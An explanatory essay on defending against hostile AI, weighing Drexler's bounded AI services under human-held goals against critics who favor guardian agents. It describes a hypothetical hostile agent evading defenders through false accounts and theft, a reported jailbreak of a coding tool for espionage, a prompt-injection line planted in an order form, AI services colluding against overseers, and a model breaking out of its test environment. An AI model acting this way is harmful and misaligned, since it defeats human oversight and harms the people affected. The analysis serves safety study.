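# Can human institutions hold the goals of defense while AI does only bounded tasks?

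## What does defense against a hostile AI need, and who could supply it?

Defense against hostile AI means detecting, limiting and stopping AI systems that act against people and resist being stopped. It borrows from computer security, intelligence work, policing and emergency management. The main dispute is whether this defense needs an AI with goals of its own. Some researchers think only such an AI could keep up with a hostile one. Others would leave the goals to human institutions, such as security agencies, incident response teams and the bodies that coordinate them, and give AI systems only bounded tasks. An institution here means an organization whose roles, rules and mandate outlast its individual members.

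"Hostile" here describes a system's behavior, not its feelings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates a passive form, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems under competitive pressure or out of trust, from an active form, in which AI systems get around human oversight or oppose it. Hostile AI includes the active form and a case that paper sets aside, in which somebody deliberately turns an AI on a target. The two may look much the same to a defender for quite a while. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and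 how bad it could get, so defenders have to justify their measures without knowing the size of the threat.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical attack, an AI agent rents computing power from a cloud provider through forty accounts in false names and runs copies of itself there. Some of the copies steal from a bank's customers in small transfers. Others set up a shell company that uses the stolen money to order equipment and materials from a laboratory supplier, and none of the defenders knows what the order is for.

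Three organizations each see part of a hostile agent's plan. The cloud provider's abuse team spots an odd payment pattern, suspends a dozen accounts and closes the ticket. The bank's fraud desk refunds two hundred customers and closes the case. A clerk at the supplier finds the shell company's papers suspicious and refuses the order. The agent then opens accounts with another provider, leaves the bank alone for six weeks and orders from a different supplier in smaller lots. All three organizations detected a problem and did their jobs properly, but they only delayed the plan by a few weeks.

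Attackers like this have human forerunners. The closest official description is the *advanced persistent threat*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's term for a skilled, well-resourced adversary that combines cyber, physical and deceptive means. It pursues its objectives repeatedly over a long period and adapts to the defender's resistance. Sometimes it only establishes itself in a network so that it can act later.

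If AI replaces the human team, the result is an integrated AI adversary, meaning a hostile AI, or many copies acting together, that plans across domains with little internal delay. A criminal gang has to find people who know banking and people who know laboratories and get them to trust each other, which forty copies of one agent might not need to do, although this assumes that the copies cooperate smoothly. A partial precedent predates the AI agent incidents of 2026. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025, in which an allegedly state-sponsored group manipulated the company's programming tool, Claude Code, into carrying out much of an espionage operation autonomously, at request rates that no human could reach. That case falls well short of the invented one because it was limited to cyber espionage and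 had people behind it.

### Goals, persistence and integration

Goal-directedness means choosing actions because they serve an aim, and changing them when they stop serving it. A thermostat is not goal-directed, because a person picked the temperature and the thermostat keeps the heater running even if somebody leaves a window open. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) excludes thermostats for a similar reason, which is that they cannot adapt when the relation between their actions and the results changes.

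*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a number. In its example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. Someone who knows nothing about the mouse can only give each direction a 50% chance, but someone who supposes that it wants the cheese may predict better. The measure is that improvement, calculated as the average log-probability of the mouse's moves under the best goal-based prediction, minus the same average under the 50% prediction. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

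The measure is also zero for any aim that a system's choices cannot affect. So a working group on AI crime is not directed at stopping the agent if it cannot suspend accounts or freeze transfers and nobody reads its reports, even if its founding document states that aim.

It is harder to tell whether a given AI "really" has a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the assumptions behind both usual methods, which are studying a system's behavior and studying its internal workings. Defenders mostly don't need an answer. If assuming that the thefts pay for a laboratory order helps the bank predict next week's thefts, the bank can use that assumption.

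Persistence means keeping to an aim over time, through setbacks and changes of staff or circumstances, even if the methods change. Chin and colleagues describe how someone whose plan fails can keep the high-level goal and replace the sub-goals beneath it, as when a rejected job applicant applies elsewhere. The invented agent did this when it changed suppliers. On the defending side, persistence would mean that an investigator still treats the matter as open after six quiet weeks, or that a successor picks up the file when that investigator leaves.

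Integration means combining information and action from several domains (networks, money, biology, physical security) under one aim. In the example, somebody would have to consider the abuse ticket, the fraud case and the clerk's refusal together, and act on all three at about the same time, because freezing a bank account alone would mainly warn the agent to move its copies.

Without these functions, individual detections are not enough to defend against the agent. A detection rule loses its value once the agent learns to avoid it. If the agent waits until a case is closed, nobody reopens it. When it moves between domains, each organization sees only what looks like an ordinary nuisance. Better identity checks at all three companies would have hindered the agent, and such checks need no goals to work. But someone has to keep finding and replacing the ones that fail for as long as the agent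 keeps trying.

### Tasks, services and agents

A bounded task is a piece of work with a set input, output, time and budget, after which the system stops. For example, a system might take forty accounts and last month's payments and list, within ten minutes, the accounts that share a card. An AI service is an AI system, or several combined, that performs bounded tasks on request. These terms draw heavily on the work of Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) described services as things that AI systems do for someone "in bounded time with bounded resources".

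The bounds limit an AI's task without limiting its intelligence. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), the long report that followed the talk, uses translation as its main example. An AI that translates chemistry books does better if it knows chemistry, and better still if it knows history and psychology. It could know more than any human and would still take in one text, output another and stop. A complex service can also consist of specialized ones, some of which coordinate the rest.

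An AI agent pursues an aim over many steps and chooses the steps itself. "Find whoever is behind these accounts and keep them out" is the kind of order an agent would carry out. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science and identifies four properties that agents have to varying degrees: autonomy, effect on the surroundings, complexity of goals, and generality. In the paper's example, an AI financial adviser that executes trades worth millions of dollars has more effect than one that can only recommend trades.

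The border between services and agents is blurry, as Drexler admits. He would call a self-driving car an agent, because it plans and acts in the world, and also a service, because it does a limited job for someone. For defense, the important distinction is whether a system chooses its own next job when one ends. A self-driving car that has arrived does not decide where people should go next. The agent in the cloud accounts decides what to do next every day, so a person or system on the defending side has to make matching decisions.

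### Which jobs need a holder of the goal?

The defense in the example consists of six jobs. Each includes work that could be given to an AI service, and most also include work that such a service would not cover.

| Job | What an AI service could do as a bounded task | What is left for a holder of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Score every account, transfer or order against known patterns | Changing the patterns once the agent adapts |
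| Connect | Compare two given sets of records | Suspecting that the bank's and the supplier's records belong together, and getting hold of both |
| Decide the aim | Draft options with their likely costs | Choosing: evict the agent now, or watch it and learn what the order is for |
| Set limits | Estimate how many innocent customers a freeze would hit | Choosing how many are acceptable, and answering for it |
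| Act | Suspend the listed accounts and report the result | Calling it off when it no longer helps |
| Follow up for months | Run the same search each week at other providers, banks and suppliers | Ordering the twentieth search after nineteen empty ones |

This division of work fits a criterion from Chin and colleagues, which is how soon anyone can tell that a decision was wrong. Difficulty does not explain it, since scoring millions of transfers is hard and ordering a twentieth search is mostly dull. Routine operational decisions are easy to check. If the service suspends an honest customer's account, the customer will complain within hours. Strategic decisions, meaning choices of aims, limits and plans, are hard to prove wrong at the time and often long afterwards. If the defenders choose to watch the agent a little longer and the order ships in the meantime, they may learn of the mistake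 months later. There are also far fewer past strategic decisions to train an AI on. Chin and colleagues conclude that groups can let AI set low-level goals, with checks, and may need to confine it to an advisory role on high-level ones.

The "Connect" row is awkward because comparing two lists is a very bounded task, but people ask for the comparison only when they already half suspect a common plan. A standing service could compare everything with everything, if privacy law permits. It would find many coincidences, and someone with an aim in mind would have to decide which ones matter. The service would therefore still need a goal-holder, but at a later stage, which may be more convenient.

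### Three places where the goal could sit

**People and institutions could hold the goals**, which is the arrangement Drexler's proposal favors. In the example, the provider, the bank, the supplier and the police form a joint team with a shared file. AI services compare the records, draft the options and run the weekly searches, and a named officer decides what happens next. The concept of a goal allows for this. Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system that achieves it, and they count groups as entities. The United States set itself the goal of a moon landing and used up to 400,000 workers to reach it. A group can also hold a goal without a leader. The French mathematicians who published as Nicolas Bourbaki set out in the 1930s to put modern mathematics on a rigorous footing, and they kept to that aim by meeting regularly and criticizing every draft together.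 The obvious drawback of the joint team is that the work has to wait for a person between any two tasks.

**An AI agent could hold the goal of defense.** The defenders give their own agent a standing order to find the adversary and keep it out, and access to all three companies' systems. The agent notices signs of the adversary, connects them, acts and follows up without passing the matter between offices. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put full autonomy, where a system does everything without oversight, at the top of their scale. They advise against it unless the system's effects are wholly contained and its capabilities are robustly aligned and tightly limited. This agent could hardly meet the containment condition, because its job is to chase an adversary through a cloud provider, a bank and a supplier. If its goal is slightly wrong, the bank would have a second uncontrolled agent in its systems.

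**In a mixture**, people set the aims and limits, and machines act within them. The joint team might approve in advance a 48-hour freeze on up to two hundred accounts that share a card with the original forty. Anything beyond that would go back to the officer. Ordinary firms work in a similar way. A delivery company sets the route and schedule, and the driver decides how to handle the truck. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, a mixture covers systems that do most tasks alone but depend on people for critical decisions, and systems that do everything alone as long as circumstances stay within a stated range.

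Those are rather different things, so "mixture" may be too broad a label to be very informative. The same authors point out that a system gains autonomy only when outside direction becomes less frequent or weaker. If the machine revises its own sub-goals all day and the officer only signs a weekly summary, people hold the goal mostly in name. Chin and colleagues would say control is lost as soon as the sub-goals stop serving the higher goal, even if the machine achieves all of them.

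The choice among these arrangements depends on whether institutions can supply the three functions at all, and whether they can do so in time. Supplying them includes keeping the same aim through quiet months and staff changes, and combining what a cloud provider, a bank and a supplier each know. Chin and colleagues use the comparison of a heating system, which needs enough heat and must also react about as fast as the weather changes. If the agent can move its copies in an hour but the joint team needs a day to convene, the team may freeze forty accounts that are already empty, even with the right aim, good evidence and full legal authority.

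## How would people keep the goals while AI does the tasks?

A team that needs a day to convene can still direct a defense that reacts in seconds, as long as the team doesn't have to make the fast decisions. Eric Drexler's proposal in his 2019 report on AI services depends on this division. People would make the strategic decisions, choosing among options that AI systems have drafted, while machines would make many of the tactical decisions that come up while someone carries out a plan.

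### Options instead of decisions

Drexler accepts that competition will push people to let machines decide wherever they decide better than a person, weighing speed and quality together. His examples include missile defense and high-frequency trading, where a side that waits for human decisions may lose. In strategy there is usually less hurry, mistakes are more serious, and it may be unclear what counts as success, so quality matters more than speed. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so people can benefit from its reasoning and still make the choice themselves.

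A strategy that people develop slowly can still include fast responses. US planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it provides for a swift and overwhelming counterstrike. The joint team could argue for a week about the freeze on accounts that share a card, but once the team agrees, the freeze takes a second. This is pre-authorization, meaning advance approval for a stated action under stated conditions.

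Drexler would also have AI systems use Pareto criteria to select the options, since costs, benefits and risks may have no common unit. These criteria rule out an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Suppose an AI service considers three plans for the joint team. Plan A freezes 300 innocent customers' accounts and stops the thefts in one day. Plan B freezes 50 and takes a week. Plan C freezes 400 and takes two days. The service can drop C, because A freezes fewer accounts and stops the thefts sooner. To rank A against B, it would need to know how many innocent customers' accounts are worth freezing to prevent a day of theft, and it leaves that judgment to people.

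The obvious weakness is that people can't choose a plan that no system proposed. To address this, Drexler would have several systems compete to propose and criticize plans, and would avoid optimizing their advice for acceptance. He admits that market competition may still favor systems that produce "perversely appealing messages." He also suggests that a decision-maker under time pressure could scan the options and choose by gut feeling. That would keep a person formally in charge, but the AI systems would have done most of the thinking in preparing the options.

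### Four steps to a prepared world

The argument about options explains how people could direct a defense, but it does not show that the defense would win. For that, Drexler relies on preparation. He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, under which an AI has a "superpower" in hacking, for example, only if it is substantially better at hacking than the rest of civilization combined. An AI could therefore hack far better than any human and still have no superpower, because the defenders' systems might hack just as well.

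Drexler would prepare the world in four steps:

1. **Design contests.** Some AI systems look for ways to attack, and others design defenses. The simulations favor the attackers in the quality of their means and the defenders, heavily, in quantity.
2. **Early deployment.** The defenders build what the contests showed to be necessary, with resources to spare, before the threat appears.
3. **Surveillance.** They collect enough information to put a reliable upper limit on the physical capabilities of any untrusted actor.
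4. **Security measures.** They use ample resources to forestall threats, but intervene as mildly as a good design permits.

In the invented case, a contest might have uncovered the trick of ordering in small lots from several suppliers. Surveillance would have tracked the total equipment that reached each unknown buyer, and the security measure could have been as mild as holding one shipment. The thefts from the bank might well have continued, though, because Drexler's four steps aim mainly at physical security, which he calls the foundational problem.

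The whole case needs six premises, which Drexler defends in different chapters:

1. Broad, highly capable AI services arrive before dangerous agents of similar ability.
2. Defensive work divides into bounded tasks, and the systems that do these tasks do not collude or turn into an agent together.
3. Nobody effectively opposes the preparation.
4. Preparation gives the defenders such an advantage in resources that even a superintelligent agent cannot get past them.
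5. Surprises that call for strategic rethinking at more than human speed are rare.
6. The people in charge want to keep the strategic decisions, and manage to.

Drexler expects senior people to keep their authority because he thinks the risks grow and the benefits shrink as they hand higher-level decisions to AI. He thinks only more powerful people are likely to push them out. This is a reasonable guess about who will sign the orders, but a weaker guide to who will have shaped them, since an official can be very attached to the right to decide and still approve the first option every time.

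### Do the services come first?

Drexler expects developers to automate AI research piece by piece, with many separate tools. Any technology good enough to build a superintelligent agent would then be good enough to build superintelligent services, including advice and security, and developers could build those first. He usually writes that services "will (or readily could)" precede such agents. The words in parentheses weaken the claim a lot, because developers who could build the defenses first might not bother.

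Drexler thinks that somebody will probably build general agents unless others actively prevent it, and that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents. A full range of services would even include building a dangerous agent. He singles out agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, as a particularly difficult problem. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, an otherwise sympathetic guide, lists when people would want agents as one of the important questions he says little about.

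The record up to late 2026 supports half of the premise, in that broad services did arrive. In *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Clark (2026) describes going on a morning hike while AI systems read thousands of research papers, and coming back to reports that would each have taken perhaps a week of sustained work. Clark works at Anthropic and is not a typical user, but the example gives an idea of how broad the services had become by January 2026.

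Developers have built agents as well as bounded services. Drexler had expected specialized systems for specialized jobs, but developers built large language models, general systems that learn from huge amounts of text. The same model can translate a letter or run a long project. In 2023 he conceded that such models might make general agents more directly accessible than he had thought, and that the development of such agents seemed likely. Clark planned next to build "lieutenant agents" that would hand out work overnight. They would choose the next job when one ended, which is what separates an agent from a service. Attackers have used agents too. The espionage operation that Anthropic reported in 2025 ran largely on the company's own programming tool.

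None of this refutes the premise, which concerns superintelligent agents. But it shortens the defenders' head start, which helps only if they use it. In a September 2026 statement quoted by Willison (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the need to build defensive systems the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He said AI would have to secure infrastructure and "protect against rogue agents in real time". OpenAI sells such models, so his argument warrants some skepticism. Still, he described the defenses largely as work to come, whereas Drexler's second step has them in place before the threat.

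The premise about resources has a similar problem. Drexler writes that security systems could have "arbitrarily large advantages" in analysis, planning, intelligence collection and equipment, and he expects the world's total AI capacity to far exceed that of any single system. This seems right as long as many organizations have capable AI. But he also notes that fast progress with proprietary tools could open wide gaps between the leading developer and the rest. If the hostile agent came from the leader's own laboratory, everyone else might have a hundred times as many computers but a worse model.

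### Would nobody object?

Under the heading "Unopposed preparation enables strong defensive capabilities", Drexler argues that civilizations will want security and could mobilize enormous resources for it. He gives no reason there to think that the preparation will be unopposed, and just before this passage he sets aside the "thorny, path-dependent questions" of what people want and do.

If the defenders finish before hostile agents exist, those agents cannot interfere, but governments still can. Surveillance that measures what every untrusted actor could physically do would look threatening to a country with a secret weapons program, and perhaps to many countries without one. Drexler acknowledges that nominally defensive systems can often attack, which leads rivals to arm in turn, and he hopes for genuinely defensive ones. But he also objects to a rival proposal, in which an AI agent takes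 control of the world on humanity's behalf, because powerful actors might act first to stop it. A worldwide security service is less alarming, but some of the same actors might try to stop it too.

Drexler later looked for a way around this in *AI Prospects*, an online series of essays. Under the plan in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (December 2024), governments keep competing for now and switch to jointly verified defenses when the risks have become too large to ignore. In the meantime, analysts draft the contingency plans. Drexler argues that drafting "need not trigger opposition", and he is probably right, because defense ministries make many plans that their ministers would never announce.

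The late switch gives less protection than the 2019 version, however, because only the plans are ready before the threat appears, not the defenses themselves. Drexler thinks a change of military posture might take years, or months if events move fast, and a hostile agent that appears before then would meet whatever defenses already exist. At the time, he described even the plans as "crucial, but [...] not yet in place".

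### How rare are the surprises?

Most surprises require only fast tactical responses, which the proposal already leaves to machines. The difficult ones make the strategy itself obsolete within minutes. Drexler expects few of these, particularly if decision-makers have used superintelligent advice to think ahead. He also argues that small surprises usually come before large ones. For example, small aircraft crashed before large ones, and AI developers, who study odd behavior closely, would probably encounter an impressive new capability before an overwhelming one.

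This is a good argument about accidents, but it is weaker against an adversary, which can look for a situation nobody planned for and deliberately bring it about. Rare cases also happen more often as the number of incidents grows. If hostile agents caused a thousand serious incidents a year and one in five hundred required an immediate change of strategy, there would still be two such cases a year.

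As a fallback, Drexler proposes that strategies approved by people could allow "great flexibility under extraordinary circumstances". Suppose the agent in the invented attack moves its stolen money through a hospital's account. The joint team has approved freezes of linked accounts, but nobody thought of hospitals, and a freeze would stop the hospital's payroll and drug deliveries. If the approval is narrow, the system waits for the officer, and the agent gets the money out. If the approval is flexible enough to cover the case, the system decides how much disruption to a hospital is acceptable. That is a choice of limits, so the system has made a strategic decision that is labeled tactical. More flexibility reduces the waiting only by leaving such choices to the system.

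The premise is therefore hardest to check where it matters most. Pachocki's call for real-time protection is consistent with it, since a machine can act in real time under a human strategy. Ordinary successes are only weak evidence for it. A useful test would record how often defenders had to change their aims or limits during an incident, and how much time they had to do so.

### Who would run the security services?

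The four steps describe what the defenders do but not who commands them. Drexler calls the services "impartial" and admits that the idea raises more questions than he can explore, including questions about security policy, physical enforcement, the entrenchment of constitutional orders and the coexistence of different legal systems. He also leaves open whether the interests of powerful, cautious actors would align well enough to make the transition possible.

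Drexler gives a strong reason to think that people could choose the goals, but he doesn't say which people or how they would settle disagreements. That is a large gap in a proposal that relies on people to set the goals. An alliance, a world body and fifty national agencies would set different aims and tolerate different mistakes. Whoever commanded worldwide surveillance and enforcement would also have a good deal of power over everybody else, however well the AI systems behaved.

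### From services to institutions

By 2023 Drexler had restated the proposal for language models, under the name "open agencies". People prompt several models with a goal. The models produce many plans, other models criticize the plans, and people discard most of them. Separate AI agents with limited tasks then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while others monitor the results. One very capable model could in principle fill all of these AI roles.

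Drexler allows an exception for narrow tasks that need fast decisions, such as driving, where a single agent may do perfectly well. The open agency suits long projects like building a factory. Defense includes both kinds of work. Redesigning the bank's identity checks is a bit like building a factory, but chasing copies of an agent from one cloud provider to the next is more like driving. He also concedes that making dangerous goals unachievable "may require a degree of human coordination that is difficult to achieve".

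*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (January 2025) deals with the worry that the AI systems in such an arrangement might collude against the people in charge. Drexler adapts an argument from his 2019 report. Collusion is easy among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and know that they are all in the same position. Designers can reverse each of these conditions, and often have practical reasons to. Applied to the joint team, the reversal has side effects:

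| Condition that hinders collusion | Likely effect on the joint team's work |
|---|---|
| Many different systems, some of them critics | More checks on each freeze, and more reports to reconcile |
| Few channels between systems | The system that reads bank records cannot consult the one that reads supplier orders |
| One-off decisions, without memory of earlier ones | The twentieth weekly search starts afresh unless a person keeps the file |
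| No shared knowledge of the situation | No single system sees the whole suspected plan |

These measures make the AI systems safer as a group partly by denying them persistence and integration. This fits the proposal, in which people supply both, but it means the AI systems cannot easily make up for a team that forgets the case or never connects the bank with the supplier. A designer could open a channel between the two systems, but that would make collusion somewhat easier. Preventing collusion also does not remove every risk. In the 2019 report, Drexler warned that services might develop agent-like behavior through their interactions without anyone intending it, and called for further study.

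The latest version, Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which Clark discussed in January 2026, is explicitly modeled on ordinary institutions. It lists four things that keep large human projects on course: authority, delegation, accountability and review. In the joint team, the officer has the authority to order a search and delegates it to an AI service with a deadline and a budget. Someone has to account for the result, and reviewers compare it with the aim and change the plan if necessary. None of this requires the officer to know what the service, or a human colleague, is "really" thinking. Drexler's example is spaceflight, in which people reached the Moon although no single person understood the whole project.

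The Apollo program is a good example of how far an institution can carry a goal that no member could achieve alone. But its engineers did not face an opponent that adapted to their progress, as a hostile agent would.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* cites the previous two years of AI development as support for this view, because AI products increasingly combine several components and "agentic" products mostly organize work on set tasks. Clark finds much of the argument sensible. The claim about components fits how many people use AI, but the claim about agentic products is less secure, since Clark also looked forward to systems that would work "increasingly of their own free will". Bounded tasks have proved practical and popular, but people also seem to want AI that does more.

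In the same essay, Drexler predicts that AI will get around obstacles, partly by "bypassing inflexible organizations entirely". He welcomes this as a way past bottlenecks, but it fits awkwardly with his proposal. The proposal needs organizations such as security agencies to hold the goals, and an agency that needs three signatures before it can share a file is also inflexible.

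## Why do critics say the defender must itself be an AI agent?

Most of Drexler's critics accept that bounded services will be useful, but doubt that people using them could hold off an AI agent. Some would therefore give the whole job of defense, including its goals, to another agent. The critics argue that agents are faster, perform better, and find connections a committee would miss, and that agents already exist while the protective services do not.

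Each of these arguments supports giving an AI the goal of defense only if a service acting under pre-authorization would not be enough. Otherwise, it supports fast machine action within limits that people set.

### Speed

In a 2023 reply to Drexler's update of his report, one reader argued that somebody will build unified agents anyway, because they are profitable and will later appeal to armies and politicians too. Drexler also thinks somebody will probably build them. The reader concluded that people should build "guardian" agents, aligned with human interests, which could complete the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) as quickly as a rogue agent. An open agency, where people choose among plans, would take longer to complete each loop.

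John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, devised the OODA loop for fighter pilots: observe, orient (work out what the observations mean), decide and act. A pilot who gets through the loop faster acts on current information while the opponent is still reacting to an earlier position. If the hypothetical agent moves its copies every hour, the joint team's list of accounts may be a day old, and so 24 moves out of date, by the time the officer approves a freeze.

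The argument is also about competition. If a defender who automates slightly less than the attacker loses, each side must be able to automate as much as the other, which could eventually mean automating everything. The reader made an exception for psychological warfare, which unfolds slowly enough that an open agency's delays should not matter much.

The best reply is that the officer does not have to take part in every round. Suppose the defenders' software needs ten minutes to trace the moved copies and one second to freeze the new accounts. If the officer has approved these steps in advance, the defenders' loop takes about ten minutes, against the attacker's hour. A guardian agent probably wouldn't trace copies any faster, since it could run on the same model. It would save time only in rounds that call for a new aim or limit, such as the one where the money passes through a hospital.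 So the need for speed is a reason to let machines act quickly, but it is a reason to let them choose the aim only to the extent that attackers can force such rounds often.

Speed can also hurt the defender. As Raghavan and Schneier (2025) put it in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, "millisecond decisions result in millisecond compromises." They point out that an AI agent has to observe material that its adversary may have written. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which an AI follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read. In the example, the hostile agent could add a line to the shell company's order form saying that the police have cleared the buyer and that all linked accounts should be released. A guardian with access to the bank might comply within seconds.

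According to one argument, a system can have only two of three qualities: being fast, smart or secure. A fast, smart system cannot verify its inputs. A smart, secure one is slow because it checks everything. A fast, secure one has deliberately limited abilities. A service that can only freeze listed accounts is close to fast and secure, while a careful human team is smart and secure. Drexler's proposal divides the work roughly this way. A guardian would need all three qualities. However, the claimed limit is an unproven judgment about current language models. The hostile agent is subject to the same limit, so defenders could plant false information for it to find.

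### Performance

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues against relying on systems that only advise. A tool AI works out the best action and shows it to a person, as Google Maps shows a route, while an agent AI takes the action itself.

Branwen's economic argument uses Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less as the slow parts come to take up most of the time. If people account for a fraction *h* of the total time, better machines can never make the process more than 1/*h* times as fast. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a person can at most double its speed. If approval takes 23 of the joint team's 24 hours, infinitely fast computers would make the defense 24/23 times as fast, a gain of about 4%.

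People may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves the computer suggested. Branwen writes that from around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The human contribution shrank to preparing openings.

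The more ambitious argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because choosing actions helps a system learn and think. Branwen argues that an agent can do whatever a tool can, since it can always refrain from acting and just give advice, and that it can do better where action helps. The best agent is therefore at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when to refrain and enough time to make up for what it loses by experimenting.

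These arguments are quite persuasive against AI that only gives advice, but Drexler's services can also act, for example by suspending a list of accounts. Many of Branwen's examples of useful agency are small choices that a bounded service could make too, such as which part of an image to examine closely or when to stop a medical trial early. One of his examples even favors modest agency. If customers choose among *n* queues at random, the expected longest delay grows roughly like log *n* / log log *n*, but if each customer compares two queues and joins the better one, it grows only like log log *n*. Comparing three or more adds comparatively little.

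The proof also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool at a given task. It leaves out the harm an agent could do if its aim were slightly wrong. Such an agent can do everything a tool can do, and also do things its owners would have forbidden. This hardly matters in chess, because the aim never changes and a bad move harms nobody outside the game. Players could let a computer choose every move without letting it decide what counts as winning.

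The argument is stronger as a prediction about what people will build. Branwen accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that AI companies build agents because their users want them. The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the "Human-in-the-Loop" Luxury in Modern Defense*, a column for procurement officers, investors and policy analysts, contrasts a system that forecasts a storm with one that moves the fleet to safety before the rain starts. The second system is clearly more useful, but moving the fleet could still be a bounded task if an admiral has approved the harbors.

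The pressure to use an agent may even come from the planning services. *Tools want to become agents* describes a tool AI whose controller asks for the best plan within the available resources. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may well use it as an agent. The joint team, for example, might be offered a Plan D that gives the AI standing authority to pursue the adversary, freezes 40 innocent customers' accounts and stops the thefts in six hours. The best earlier plans froze 300 accounts and took a day, or froze 50 and took a week. Plan D is better on both counts, so a service that applies Drexler's Pareto criteria would drop the earlier plans and offer only Plan D. They would return to the list only if the team added a third criterion, such as how easily people could stop the plan.

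*Aren't AIs just tools?* also claims that as developers train AI systems to be more effective, the systems "tend to get more driven" and behave more like agents, whether or not anyone wants that. The page cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This claim is more awkward for Drexler, because if the tendency is general, some bounded services will not stay bounded. But it counts at least as much against a guardian, since developers who cannot reliably produce a docile tool have little reason to expect a loyal agent with access to a bank.

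### Integration

In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo (2019) sums up his objection to comprehensive AI services (CAIS), Drexler's name for the whole arrangement, as a dilemma. More powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

Ngo gives the example of writing his own comments. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He did not see how one service could do the understanding while another did the writing. He objects to people having to specify, or at least understand, what each part of an AI system does and how the parts connect, though he does not object to separate parts themselves. Systems that learn their own internal structure already tend to outperform those that people design by hand.

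In the invented attack, the bank's service might report "two hundred small thefts, all refunded" and the supplier's service "one suspicious order, refused". Both reports are accurate, but neither gives the sum of the thefts, which equals the price of the order, because neither company had a reason to include it. An agent that can see both files might spot the match at once, while the joint team would spot it only if somebody asked for the totals.

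General models considerably weaken this objection. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a partly sympathetic post from 2023, argues that Drexler's report neglected them. That was a failure of prediction, but the models help his proposal here. A single model can read all three companies' files and list the possible connections by noon, which is still a bounded task, however much the model has to understand. But using one model for all three companies means relaxing some of Drexler's precautions against collusion, which keep the bank's system and the supplier's system apart.

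Somebody has to decide what to do after each bounded task ends. Ngo expects that combining many services for new tasks would require an "overseer" that understands the world broadly and runs for long periods to carry out and monitor complex plans. If the overseer had goals of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, and says the real disagreement would then be about how well such a system could compete. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* combines human guidance with delegated planning, so that people do part of the overseer's job. This makes the arrangement safer, but officials must then understand the adversary well enough to choose the right next task.

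This is the best of the four arguments for letting an AI hold the aim. Nobody can list in advance every question an investigation will raise, and which ones are worth asking depends on its purpose. An agent that had followed the case for months might choose questions better than an officer who reads summaries. It is less clear whether it would choose better than a good investigator with the same files and a capable AI service.

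Putting everything into one system also has a drawback. Raghavan and Schneier note that an AI's memory can preserve a successful attack. Clearing the memory removes the planted instruction but also the context. If a guardian treated the false line about the police as true, it could carry the mistake from its dealings with the supplier into its dealings with the bank and the cloud provider. A separate service that never processed the order form would not share the error.

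Ngo also doubts that people would keep the overseer's job. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, the firm has little reason to keep the executive. The firm might end up with one system told to maximize shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. The joint team's officer could face the same pressure, though an agency may wait years to learn whether its strategy worked, while a firm can compare profits every quarter.

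### The order of arrival

Capable general agents had spread by 2026, while the comprehensive security services Drexler proposed were still mostly plans. Critics can reasonably conclude that defenders don't have time to wait for them. Ngo was more pessimistic. He thought the first strongly superhuman general AI would most likely be an agent with open-ended aims. Even if services reached that level first, he expected unified agents to overtake them eventually, because such agents would have a more efficient structure and work harder at improving themselves. He also warned against relying on global coordination to prevent this.

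Critics who make this argument fear that one agent will get far ahead of everyone else. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which Drexler quotes at length, lists hacking as one of six "superpowers" an AI could have, along with improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, technology research and economic production. An agent that outdid the rest of civilization in several of these areas could gain a decisive advantage.

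Drexler answers by distinguishing superpowers from "supercapabilities", his term for abilities that are enormous by present standards. Superintelligence brings supercapabilities, but whether it also brings superpowers depends on what abilities everyone else has, and people can influence that by preparing.

If one agent did get that far ahead, a guardian might not help either. By Bostrom's definition, only one agent at a time can have a given superpower. If the hostile agent has the hacking superpower, it already outmatches the rest of civilization, including any guardian. The guardian would have to gain that superpower first, or stop anyone else from gaining it. Gaining it first would mean asking people to trust one agent with an unmatched power over everybody. Drexler thinks it is impossible to define human values in a generally acceptable way, or to build a system that people would trust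 to optimize the world for them.

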